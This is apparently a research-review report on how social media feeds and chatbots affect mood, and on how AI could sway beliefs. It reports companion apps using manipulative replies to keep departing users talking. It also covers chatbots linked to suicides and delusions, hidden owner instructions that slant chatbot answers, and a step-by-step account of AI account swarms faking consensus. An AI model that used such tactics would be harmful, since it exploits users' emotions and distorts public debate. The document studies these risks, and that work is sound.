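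The trials may have removed more social media use, because someone who agrees to avoid all social media can't move from Instagram to TikTok, as participants in the 2020 experiment could. Some researchers also recruit people who have more to gain. For *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep*, researchers chose people who spent at least two hours a day on social media and asked them mainly to cut down on passive scrolling, because they expected talking to friends online to be good for people. But in the 2020 experiment, people who used the platform more than average didn't benefit significantly more than others, so heavy use may not explain much of the difference.

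Small trials also give very uncertain results. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated benefits ranged from 0.02 SD, in a study of 151 people, to 0.47 SD, in a study of 140. Giving more weight to the more precise results lowers the average to 0.11 SD.

The larger estimate may be more accurate for people who give up all social media, and the smaller one for people who give up a single app. The experiments measure the effect of using the platforms but don't isolate the effect of ranking, because no participants kept using a platform with a different ranking.

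### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia has begun a much larger test. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The government's first evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 around the start of the ban and again about three months later. The children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and general well-being hadn't changed.

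This is weak evidence that social media is harmless, because most of the children were still using it. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using social media fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Suppose everyone in that 4.4-point drop had stopped completely and felt 0.25 SD better, as in the small trials. The average improvement across all the children would have been:

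0.044 × 0.25 = 0.011 SD

A survey of 803 children could not detect even a change several times that size. It also had no comparison group of similar children without a ban. The first survey was near the end of one school year and the second was during the next, so ordinary seasonal changes could easily have hidden a small effect.

Independent researchers found the same problem with enforcement. Barnes, Hall and colleagues followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 for *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026). More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months into the ban, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). Louise Holly, a digital health researcher at the University of Geneva, thought it was unrealistic to expect such well-established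 habits to change immediately (Internazionale, *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?*, 2026).

Even a well-enforced ban would not separate the effect of ranking from that of the rest of the platform, but laws aimed at the feed itself might. Internazionale describes a New York law that requires companies to restrict algorithmically personalised feeds for under-18s unless their parents consent. The South Korean news report *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?* (정 and 신, 2026) describes an Australian bill that would make platforms protect children from harmful features, including recommender algorithms and endless scrolling. If teenagers kept their accounts but lost the ranked feed, researchers could compare their mood with that of similar teenagers who still had it.

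### How using a platform could lower someone's mood

Researchers have proposed four main ways recommender feeds could make people depressed: people compare themselves with others, lose sleep, spend less time on better activities, or see distressing things. The evidence for each is quite different.

Braghieri and colleagues favour comparison as the explanation. A student who sees other people's social lives online may conclude that everyone else is happier and more popular. Their further analysis suggested that Facebook encouraged such comparisons, but they had no group of students who used Facebook without making them. Likes may have a similar effect. Kim Hyun-soo, a psychiatrist interviewed in the South Korean report, says that teenagers may take a missing like from friends as rejection instead of assuming that the friends are busy. A newest-first feed would still have photos and likes,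 but ranking could make the comparison worse by showing the most admired posts first.

The 2020 experiment gives some evidence that Instagram doesn't lower mood by taking time from other activities. People who left Instagram spent no more time away from their phones, so their small improvement in mood, if it was real, can't have come from extra hours outdoors or with friends. Leaving Facebook freed about nine minutes a day, which could explain part of the improvement in mood among people who left it.

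Scrolling in bed plausibly makes people lose sleep. The children in the Australian surveys slept no better after the ban, but they hadn't given up social media, so the surveys can't test this well.

Distressing content is the explanation with the clearest experimental support, because researchers changed how many hostile posts people saw on X and then measured how sad they felt. It also depends most directly on ranking. But the experiment showed only a brief effect, and political content is a small share of what people see on some platforms. It made up only about 6% of what Americans viewed on Facebook in 2020.

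### The dispute over adolescents

The fiercest argument about social media and depression is about teenagers, but nearly all the evidence from the largest experiment comes from people past school age. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* that smartphones and social media caused a large rise in mental illness among young people in the 2010s, especially girls. Researchers such as Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski think the effects are small or mixed.

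Haidt's case begins with the fact that teenagers' mental health worsened in several countries at about the time they started using social media on smartphones. Allcott and colleagues calculated from a national survey that distress among people aged 18 to 24 in the United States rose by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The improvement in this age group after leaving Instagram was about 17% as large as that rise. We can't infer from this how much of the rise Instagram caused, because spending five weeks without an app is very different from growing up among people who all use it.

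Haidt's best argument is based on this difference. An experiment that removes one person at a time could underestimate the harm of a platform that everyone uses. Suppose a 13-year-old girl feels 0.2 SD better without the comparisons she makes on Instagram, but 0.1 SD worse because she misses what her friends are discussing there. If she leaves alone, the measured benefit is 0.1 SD. If all her friends leave with her, nobody misses out and the benefit is 0.2 SD.

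There are signs of this in Australia. The share of children who thought people their age without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3% after the ban. One teenager told the eSafety Commissioner they felt less left out because more of their friends no longer had social media.

The college study gives a rough idea of how much the argument could matter, because Facebook reached a whole campus at once. Facebook's arrival had an effect about 40% larger than that of quitting Facebook individually in 2020. The difference is in the direction Haidt would expect, but the effect is still far smaller than the rise in distress. The students were also older than the girls Haidt worries about most, and they used much simpler software.

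The sceptics' best argument is that heavy use and depression can go together without one causing the other. A teenager who is already lonely may spend more time online, or an unhappy home may lead to both. Odgers made this case in a 2024 review of Haidt's book in *Nature*. The link is also weak. In a 2019 analysis of more than 350,000 adolescents, Orben and Przybylski found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That is a correlation of about 0.06, so teenagers whose use was one standard deviation above average had well-being about 0.06 standard deviations lower. Haidt and his supporters reply that this analysis combined social media with television and games, and boys with girls, which could hide a stronger link between social media and depression in girls.

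Such correlations, whether weak or strong, don't prove how large the harm is. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own participants, the results were wrong in unpredictable ways and sometimes pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment's results. This was true even when they followed the same people over time.

Recent trends also make the timing argument less convincing. Thinkable Review's essay *The Kids Are All Right Online* points out that self-reported distress among young Australians has fallen sharply since 2022, before the ban and while they were still using social media heavily. Teenage depression has also declined in the United States. These falls could have other causes and might have been larger without social media, but the earlier rise could also have had other causes.

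The sceptics have better evidence about adults, for whom the average effect is small. Haidt's claim about young girls whose whole social circle is online is harder to dismiss, because nobody has yet run a good experiment to test it.

### How a small average can hide serious harm

The average effect of leaving Facebook, 0.06 SD, could arise in very different situations. For example, suppose Facebook lowers everyone's mood by that amount, and 10% of people would have had serious symptoms without it. If mood follows a bell curve, the share with serious symptoms rises to about 11%. Nobody would notice the change in themselves, but among 100 million users, about a million more people would have serious symptoms.

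Now suppose instead that Facebook has no effect on 95% of people and all the harm falls on the other 5%. To produce the same average, each of them would have to be worse off by:

0.06 ÷ 0.05 = 1.2 SD

That is more than four times the average benefit of a psychological treatment. Benefits to some people can also hide harm to others in the average. If 10% of people felt 1 SD worse and 40% felt 0.1 SD better, the average would again fall by 0.06 SD.

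Researchers can't observe the same person with and without Facebook in the same month, so they can't tell which individuals it hurts, but they can check whether it affects some groups more than others. In the 2020 experiment, leaving Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, more than twice the improvement in any of the other three groups. This matches the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between the four groups could have been due to chance. Leaving Facebook, by contrast, helped people aged 35 and over more than younger adults.

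Younger girls may be at greater risk. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) followed adolescents recruited through Melbourne schools between the ages of 12 and 18, and estimated modest effects overall. But the researchers' 1News article, *How does social media affect children's mental well-being* (2026), reports that among girls aged 12 to 13, more than two hours of social media a day was associated with about 11 extra cases of high depressive symptoms per 100.

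If a quarter of these girls would have had such symptoms anyway, 11 extra cases would correspond to a shift of about 0.3 SD, nearly three times the Instagram effect on young women. Social media may affect 12-year-olds more than adults, but this wasn't an experiment, and some girls may have spent longer online because of problems the researchers didn't measure.

People who are already unwell may also be more affected. ZON's *Divieto social agli under 16* (2026) reports that an American Academy of Pediatrics review reached this conclusion about teenagers with mental health problems, but warned that the available studies vary in quality. Experiments on adults have had conflicting results. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of leaving Facebook, found larger benefits for people who had felt worse at the start. The 2020 experiment,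 whose Facebook part alone was about ten times as large, found no significant difference between people who began in a better or worse mood. Neither experiment included anyone under 18 or selected people with a diagnosis of depression, so both could have missed a serious effect on either group.

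## Do chatbots make their users feel worse?

Using a chatbot doesn't seem to make most people feel worse. Month-long trials have found almost no lasting effect on mood or loneliness, although some chatbots leave people more attached to them. But average results can hide serious harm to a few people. Lawsuits and news reports describe users who died by suicide or became delusional after long conversations.

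Unlike a feed, a chatbot can comfort, flatter or criticize its user directly, and many people already turn to one for company. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of these users chose a general chatbot such as ChatGPT rather than a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner.

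### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The best-known trial of ordinary chatbot use came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

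OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reported that voice use was associated with better well-being when people used it briefly and worse when they used it for long periods each day. It also reported that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence. Fang and colleagues later revised the paper, and the new version reports no significant effect of any condition they assigned.

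People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and lonely people may spend more time with ChatGPT. Fang warned against concluding that heavier use does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*. Researchers could test whether it does by asking half the participants to stop after five minutes a day and the other half to continue for an hour.

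The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could compare voice with text but could not show whether using ChatGPT is worse for people than not using it.

In a parallel study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), OpenAI used software to look for signs of emotion in nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The vast majority had none, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the rest. Some of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode had emotional conversations much of the time, and they were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. If chatbots mainly harm such users, a trial of ordinary volunteers could easily miss the harm.

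### Chatbots made to seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers, called a steering vector, that corresponded to friendly, personal behaviour. They made five versions of a Llama model by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern while the model wrote. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, confided in people and claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own.

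Each of the 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a subject, either their own life and feelings or British policy debates.

People felt about 2.5 points better after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the following weeks. By the end of the month, the warm versions had made no difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being (0.00 SD, plausible range −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which covered loneliness and social connections, was 0.04 SD better, but chance could explain that. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that a chatbot's warmth neither helps nor harms the average person much over a month.

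The subject of conversation mattered a little. People who discussed their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics. The difference is about as large as the benefit people got from leaving Facebook before the 2020 election.

The difference between the emotional and political groups might mean that talking to a chatbot about feelings does harm, or that talking to one about politics does some good. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had only one conversation. The political group came out 0.09 SD better than these people and the emotional group came out about the same, which suggests that the emotional conversations had no effect, rather than a harmful one. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, and the range they reported for the political group's gain (0.08 to 0.25) is not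 centred on the 0.09 estimate, so one of those numbers may be wrong.

The clearest effect was on attachment. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and people with a warm version scored 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Their sadness also grew faster over the month, although they enjoyed the conversations less. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

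Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they increasingly missed the chatbot while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern, or roughly 25% of people against 21%. Most of those who showed it with a warm chatbot would therefore probably have shown it with a cold one too. The label is based on trends in people's ratings and isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

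People became most attached to a moderately warm version of the chatbot, and the warmest version put some of them off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was a little over half as warm as the version that produced the most attachment, and models had been getting warmer each year. The risk is that people will spend more and more time with chatbots that do them no measurable good, and less time sleeping or seeing friends. Four weeks of ten-minute conversations is too short a period and too little use to test this.

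### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People in that trial had to stop after a few minutes. But commercial companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their owners have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since they could simply close the app. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and among very long conversations the share sometimes exceeded half. An app can therefore treat a goodbye as a sign that a user, often one of its keener ones, is about to leave.

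The researchers then tested six popular apps by the following method:

1. They had GPT-4o play the user, start a casual conversation and exchange four pairs of messages with the companion.
2. They sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the companion's reply.
3. They repeated this 200 times for each app, using a new account or a fresh conversation so that the companion wouldn't remember the last one.
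4. Two of the researchers independently sorted the 1,200 replies into six manipulative tactics or none, and analysed only the replies on which they agreed.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 27% and Chai to 14%. Flourish, an app designed for mental well-being, never did. The paper emphasises an average of 37%, which excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

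These replies came from real products, but no real user received them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random. A character written as a jealous boyfriend can be expected to object when the user leaves. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether companies instructed the models to produce such replies or the models learned to produce them in training.

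To measure how the replies affect people, the researchers built their own companion chatbot, Jessie, using GPT-4. In the first of several experiments, 1,161 adults talked to Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on those in the apps. People could then press a button to end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for this extra time but hadn't told them in advance that they would.

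| Jessie's reply | Share of the apps' manipulative replies that used this tactic | Average time people stayed afterwards | Average messages they sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (control) | | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Has "one more thing" to say before the user goes | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user by the arm and forbids them to leave | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
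| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five replies kept people talking for longer, and since the researchers assigned them at random, we can be confident that the replies were the cause. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is based on the number of messages, which started from almost nothing. But the most effective reply kept people for only an extra 82 seconds. Some of them may also have stayed because they were in a paid study and thought that Jessie's "one more thing" was part of the task.

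### Anger and curiosity as reasons to stay

Afterwards, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings to estimate which feelings explained the extra conversation.

Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time. This is consistent with people sending a quick retort and then leaving. One person told the chatbot, Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear the "one more thing". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra conversation.

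The evidence about anger is weaker than the evidence about the replies. The researchers randomly assigned the replies but couldn't assign the feelings, which people rated only after the conversation. Someone who spent a minute arguing with Jessie may have grown angrier because of the argument, so staying in the conversation may have caused some of the anger.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, even when Jessie had pretended to grab them. About 15% reacted negatively. Anger can therefore keep people typing, but the "one more thing" reply kept them longest and drew negative reactions from only 4%, compared with 33% after the arm-grabbing.

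A company would have good reason to prefer the "one more thing" reply. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to give up an app that sent it. The average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral farewell, 74 for the arm-grabbing, 70 for the begging and 43 for the "one more thing". People recognised this last reply as more manipulative than a neutral one, but they didn't seem to mind. It also worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship with the chatbot.

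A chatbot that begs its users not to leave probably makes them feel worse, especially if they have known it for a long time. Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and most people would feel little guilt about leaving a stranger. Someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year might feel a lot. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reported something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. The appeals to guilt in DeepMind's experiments may also have a stronger effect on long-term users.

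These replies are manipulative by most definitions, because they pressure or tempt a person who has already decided to leave. They can irritate people briefly, but none of the experiments measured how people felt that evening or the next week. We therefore don't know how hundreds of such replies affect a lonely person's mood.

### Daily AI use and depression

Surveys can cover far more people than these experiments, but they show less about cause. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, analysed answers that 20,847 Americans gave in April and May 2025. About one in ten used generative AI every day, and their odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher. Among people aged 45 to 64, the odds were 50% higher for daily users. epocrates' *Daily AI use tied to higher depressive symptoms* (2026) reports similar patterns for anxiety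 and irritability, and that the link was strongest in younger people and those who used AI for personal tasks.

An increase in odds can sound larger than it is. If 20 in every 100 people would otherwise have at least moderate depression, 30% higher odds would raise that to about 25.

This survey can't show that AI caused any of the extra depression, because depressed people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, as the Malay Mail (2026) noted.

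Four months later, the same researchers published a better test, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026). It used surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 that had questioned some people more than once. An emulated trial treats survey data as if it came from an experiment. The researchers compared people who used AI often at the start with people who used it less, gave more weight to some answers so that the two groups resembled each other, and looked at how both were doing later. Because they knew how depressed everyone was at the start, this method largely deals with the problem that depressed people may be drawn to AI.

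The link between AI use and depression disappeared. People who used AI several times a week or more ended up 0.18 points less depressed on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, with a plausible range from 0.94 points better to 0.59 points worse. This makes a large average harm unlikely, and it suggests that much of the link in the bigger survey came from differences between people who use AI and people who don't, rather than from the effects of using it.

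This evidence isn't as convincing as a real trial. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people came back for the follow-up, and those who had become seriously depressed may have been less likely to answer. The weighting can adjust only for things the survey asked about. The threshold for AI use was also low, at several times a week, and most people who met it were probably getting help with work or study. The result has little bearing on someone who talks to a companion chatbot for four hours a night, and the researchers say they can't exclude harm to vulnerable people.

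### Chatbots that ease depression and loneliness

In at least one trial, people with a diagnosed illness got better after using a chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. The 210 adults in the trial had depression or an anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and were randomly assigned to either Therabot or a waiting list.

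Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than being on a waiting list did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), so offering people Therabot helped them. It is less clear how much it helped. The most widely repeated figure, from Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), is that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, but this seems to compare the same people before and after treatment. People often seek help when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved anyway. If symptoms had fallen by 20% among people on the waiting list, for example, Therabot would account for only 31 of the 51 percentage points.

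A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing, while people given a new app expect it to work. A trial that gave the control group a self-help book or a different app would show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's conversation.

Heinz and colleagues pointed out that their result doesn't carry over to ordinary companion apps, which may be engaging but haven't been trained or tested to treat illness. When Kirk and colleagues had people discuss their feelings with a general model for a month, the participants' emotional health didn't improve. One reason may be that most of them weren't ill and had less room to get better.

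Companions may still help with loneliness for a while. De Freitas and colleagues report that people in their earlier research, which included a week of daily 15-minute conversations with a GPT-4 companion, became less lonely, mainly because they felt heard. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a similar result for Replika. Kirk and colleagues found no such benefit from warmer chatbots after four weeks, but people in their trial also felt less and less understood over the month. If feeling heard relieves loneliness, the relief might fade as that feeling does. The two trials differ in too many other ways to be sure. For example, Kirk and colleagues compared one kind of chatbot with another rather than with time spent alone.

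### What OpenAI's figures on crisis can show

None of these trials included many people in serious trouble. OpenAI can see far more of them. In October 2025 it estimated how many of its active users show certain warning signs in a given week, and The Star (2025) reported the results:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number in every 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
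| Explicit signs of suicidal intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT in place of real-world support | 0.15% | 150,000 |

More than a million of ChatGPT's several hundred million weekly users were discussing suicide with it each week, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

These figures measure how many troubled people use ChatGPT, not whether ChatGPT caused the trouble. In any group of that size, many people will be suicidal in a given week, and some will mention it in whatever conversation they are having. To infer harm, we would need to know how many of these users would have been suicidal without ChatGPT. Emotional reliance on ChatGPT does require using it, but a person who relies on it may have had no other support to give up. The estimates also come from OpenAI's own software, which has to detect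 rare and ambiguous remarks among a vast number of ordinary ones, so even a small share of false alarms could distort the total.

Even a low failure rate would affect many people. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to one in a hundred of the people who showed suicidal intent, that would be 1,500 people a week for every 100 million users.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and it listed long conversations among the areas where its safeguards needed strengthening. Long conversations are hard to judge partly because the danger may not be visible in any one message. A remark about finding a new home for a dog may mean nothing on its own, but after a week of hopeless messages it could be a warning. In a later post, OpenAI called recognising this kind of risk a difficult, long-term problem.

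OpenAI says its newer models do better. The Star reports that experts judged that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in high-risk conversations. OpenAI arranged the test, which assessed only the models' answers and did not track what happened to users afterwards.

### Deaths and delusions after long conversations

The most serious allegations come from individual cases. De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2023 Euronews report about a man who took his own life after a chatbot reportedly encouraged him to sacrifice himself to stop climate change, and a 2024 CNN report about a mother who holds a chatbot responsible for her son's suicide. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* mentions another family that is suing over ChatGPT's role in a boy's death. Harvard Kennedy School notes reports that chatbots can make delusions worse,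 which is plausible because some chatbots readily agree with their users.

A genuine transcript in such a case can show that a chatbot encouraged a vulnerable person or failed to direct them to help. Either would mean that a safeguard failed, and the company may be at fault for that whatever else was going on in the person's life.

It is much harder to show that the person would have lived, or stayed well, without the chatbot. People who are already suicidal or isolated may seek out long conversations, and mania can itself keep someone typing all night. The evidence that the chatbot caused the harm is stronger if the person had no earlier symptoms, if the chatbot introduced the false belief or the idea of suicide, and if a delusion faded once they stopped using it. Even then, the same crisis might have happened without the chatbot.

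Individual cases also can't show how common the harm is, because a death after a disturbing conversation becomes a news story and perhaps a lawsuit, while hardly anyone hears about it when a chatbot persuades a suicidal person to phone a friend. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which a companion chatbot seemed to reduce suicidal thoughts, so there may be people who were helped in this way. Without counting both kinds of case, nobody can say whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

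A trial large enough to show whether chatbots cause rare, severe crises would be impractical. If one person in 10,000 has such a crisis in a given month and chatbots double that risk, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be more than a hundred times the size of Kirk and colleagues' whole trial. Yet among 100 million users, the doubled risk would mean 10,000 extra crises a month. Existing trials have found no average harm, but that result is compatible with chatbots having caused all of the reported deaths or none of them.

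Companies could get closer to an answer with the data they already have. When OpenAI changes a safeguard, it could introduce the change for a random half of its users first and compare how often each half later shows signs of crisis. This would test the safeguard rather than ChatGPT as a whole, but it would measure effects on users at a scale no university could match.

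## What would have to change for AI influence to grow or to shift?

AI's influence on beliefs would grow most if persuasive systems reached many more people, because chatbots already persuade a good share of those who talk to them. More persuasive conversations and longer-lasting effects would also increase it. To reduce the harm, platforms could make feeds less infuriating by ranking posts on something other than engagement. Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them would also help, since it roughly halves the chatbot's effect.

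### How much a small advantage is worth

An AI system only slightly more persuasive than humans might have a large effect if it held millions of conversations, since small margins decide close elections. The usual objection is that few people would take part in those conversations, and that the other side would hold its own.

Both arguments fit a simple sum. If two campaigns each talk to the same share of voters, the first campaign's net gain, as a share of all voters, is roughly:

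share of voters reached × (share the first campaign wins over − share the second wins over)

Suppose one campaign's chatbot wins over 4% of the people it talks to, and the rival's canvassers win over 3%. If each side reaches 2% of voters, the campaign with the chatbot gains a net 2 voters in every 10,000 (0.02 × 0.01). If each side reaches half of all voters, it gains 50 in every 10,000. That changes the lead by one percentage point, because one side loses every voter the other gains. If the rival gets an equally good chatbot, the net gain is zero however many people the two sides reach.

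The sceptical reply seems right for ordinary campaigns, since only about one in a hundred campaign texts led to a conversation in the 2026 midterms. It is much weaker for companies that run popular chatbots and feeds, because they already have people's attention and a chatbot conversation usually includes no rival speaker.

Reach also matters less when only a few people need persuading. A chatbot that advises a minister on trade policy could change a law by persuading one person. Experiments with paid volunteers are a poor guide to this case, because a minister also hears from officials and lobbyists and has more reason than a survey participant to check a claim.

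### Chatbots that argue for their owners

A company could tell its chatbot to favour a policy, a candidate or the company's own interests. It wouldn't have to pay for an audience, because people already consult the chatbot every day.

Kalla's experiment suggests that a hidden instruction isn't enough if the chatbot waits for users to mention the subject. An owner who wanted more influence could have the chatbot bring the subject up, or choose which stories to include when someone asks for the day's news. People might then notice and switch to a competitor, which limits how far a company could go while good alternatives exist.

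The evidence about AI products on the market concerns their political slant. When researchers forced models to name a candidate in nearly 500 American races, Grok mostly chose Republicans and an OpenAI model mostly chose Democrats. Developers' choices can therefore produce very different political answers, though the companies may not have intended them.

Outsiders could look for a deliberate campaign by asking a chatbot the same few hundred political questions every week. A new model would probably change the answers on many subjects at once, while a hidden instruction would more likely change them suddenly on just one. They would also need to record how often the chatbot brings up that subject unasked, and to test many real accounts, because chatbots with memory can give different people different answers.

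### Training on changes in users' beliefs

The *Science* team trained its reward model on about 56,000 records of people's opinions before and after a conversation. Researchers have to pay for such records. A company with 100 million users could ask them to rate an issue before and after a conversation, and if one in a thousand agreed, it would have 100,000 records.

More records would let a company find improvements too small for academics to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions of a chatbot, researchers need roughly this many people for each version:

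16 × (spread of people's changes ÷ difference between the versions)²

If the changes in people's views have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting that one version is half a point more persuasive than another takes 16 × (20 / 0.5)², or 25,600 people per version. A university might manage one such test, while a large company could run dozens at the same time and keep every change that worked.

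Ten improvements of half a point each might add up to less than 5 points, because several could work in the same way, for example by fitting in more claims, and people can only read so many. The *Science* team's method also improved commercial models much less than open ones, so the best models may have less room to improve.

A company might train a persuasive chatbot without meaning to. If it rewarded the model whenever users bought a product after asking for advice, the model could learn to talk people into buying things, and perhaps some of that skill would carry over to politics. One warning sign would be a chatbot that routinely asked people's opinions before and after a discussion. Another would be a new model that persuaded people better in controlled tests without making more claims than the old one.

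### Memory and long relationships

The chatbots in most experiments have limited influence because their effects fade and they have no history with the people they talk to. A chatbot that remembered its users could address both limits by returning to a subject after a few weeks and repeating the argument that had interested someone last time.

Repeated conversations would sustain an effect more than increase it. Suppose each conversation moves someone 12.9 points, as the chatbots did in the 2026 contest, and a third of the effect survives until the next conversation a month later. The total would level off at 12.9 ÷ (1 − ⅓), or about 19 points, just after each conversation and fall to about 6 just before the next. Both figures are well above the 1.9 points that remained five to ten months after a single conversation. But the estimate is optimistic because it assumes that later conversations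 on a subject are as persuasive as the first.

A long relationship might make a chatbot more persuasive by building trust, even though personal details about users added little to persuasion in the *Science* study. People may give a friend's opinion more weight than a well-informed stranger's. Kirk and colleagues found that people grew more attached to warm chatbots over a month. Attachment could make people more willing to listen to a chatbot's political advice, but they could also miss the chatbot without taking its advice.

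An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could recruit people who had used the same companion app for at least a year and, with their consent, have a chatbot argue for an unfamiliar policy. Half would hear the argument from their usual companion, and half from the same model with no memory and a different name. If the usual companion moved people much further, and the gap was widest among those who had used it longest, the relationship would be making the companion more persuasive.

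### AI accounts that pose as a crowd

One person could use thousands of AI accounts to pretend to be a crowd. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) call these accounts a swarm. The accounts keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to how people respond. They need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

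The older method was to have many accounts post nearly the same message, which made them easy to detect. A swarm could work more like this:

1. Software maps who talks to whom on a platform and identifies communities that might be receptive.
2. AI accounts join those communities, pick up their slang and post at irregular times.
3. The accounts try out different messages, see which ones get a response, and spread the successful versions to the rest of the swarm.
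4. Accounts that appear to belong to opposing sides start to agree on the same point and like each other's posts.

Schroeder and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus". People often judge a claim partly by how many others accept it, which is sensible if those others made up their own minds. Suppose 100 people estimate the cost of a new hospital and each is typically wrong by 20%. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by only 2% (20% ÷ √100). If the same fake accounts have pushed everyone's estimate up by 10%, the average will be about 10% too high however many people take part.

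These dangers are projections, which Schroeder and colleagues say depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. The record of earlier operations is not alarming. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency relied on human workers, who are expensive and slow to try new approaches, and that it also aimed to spread distrust.

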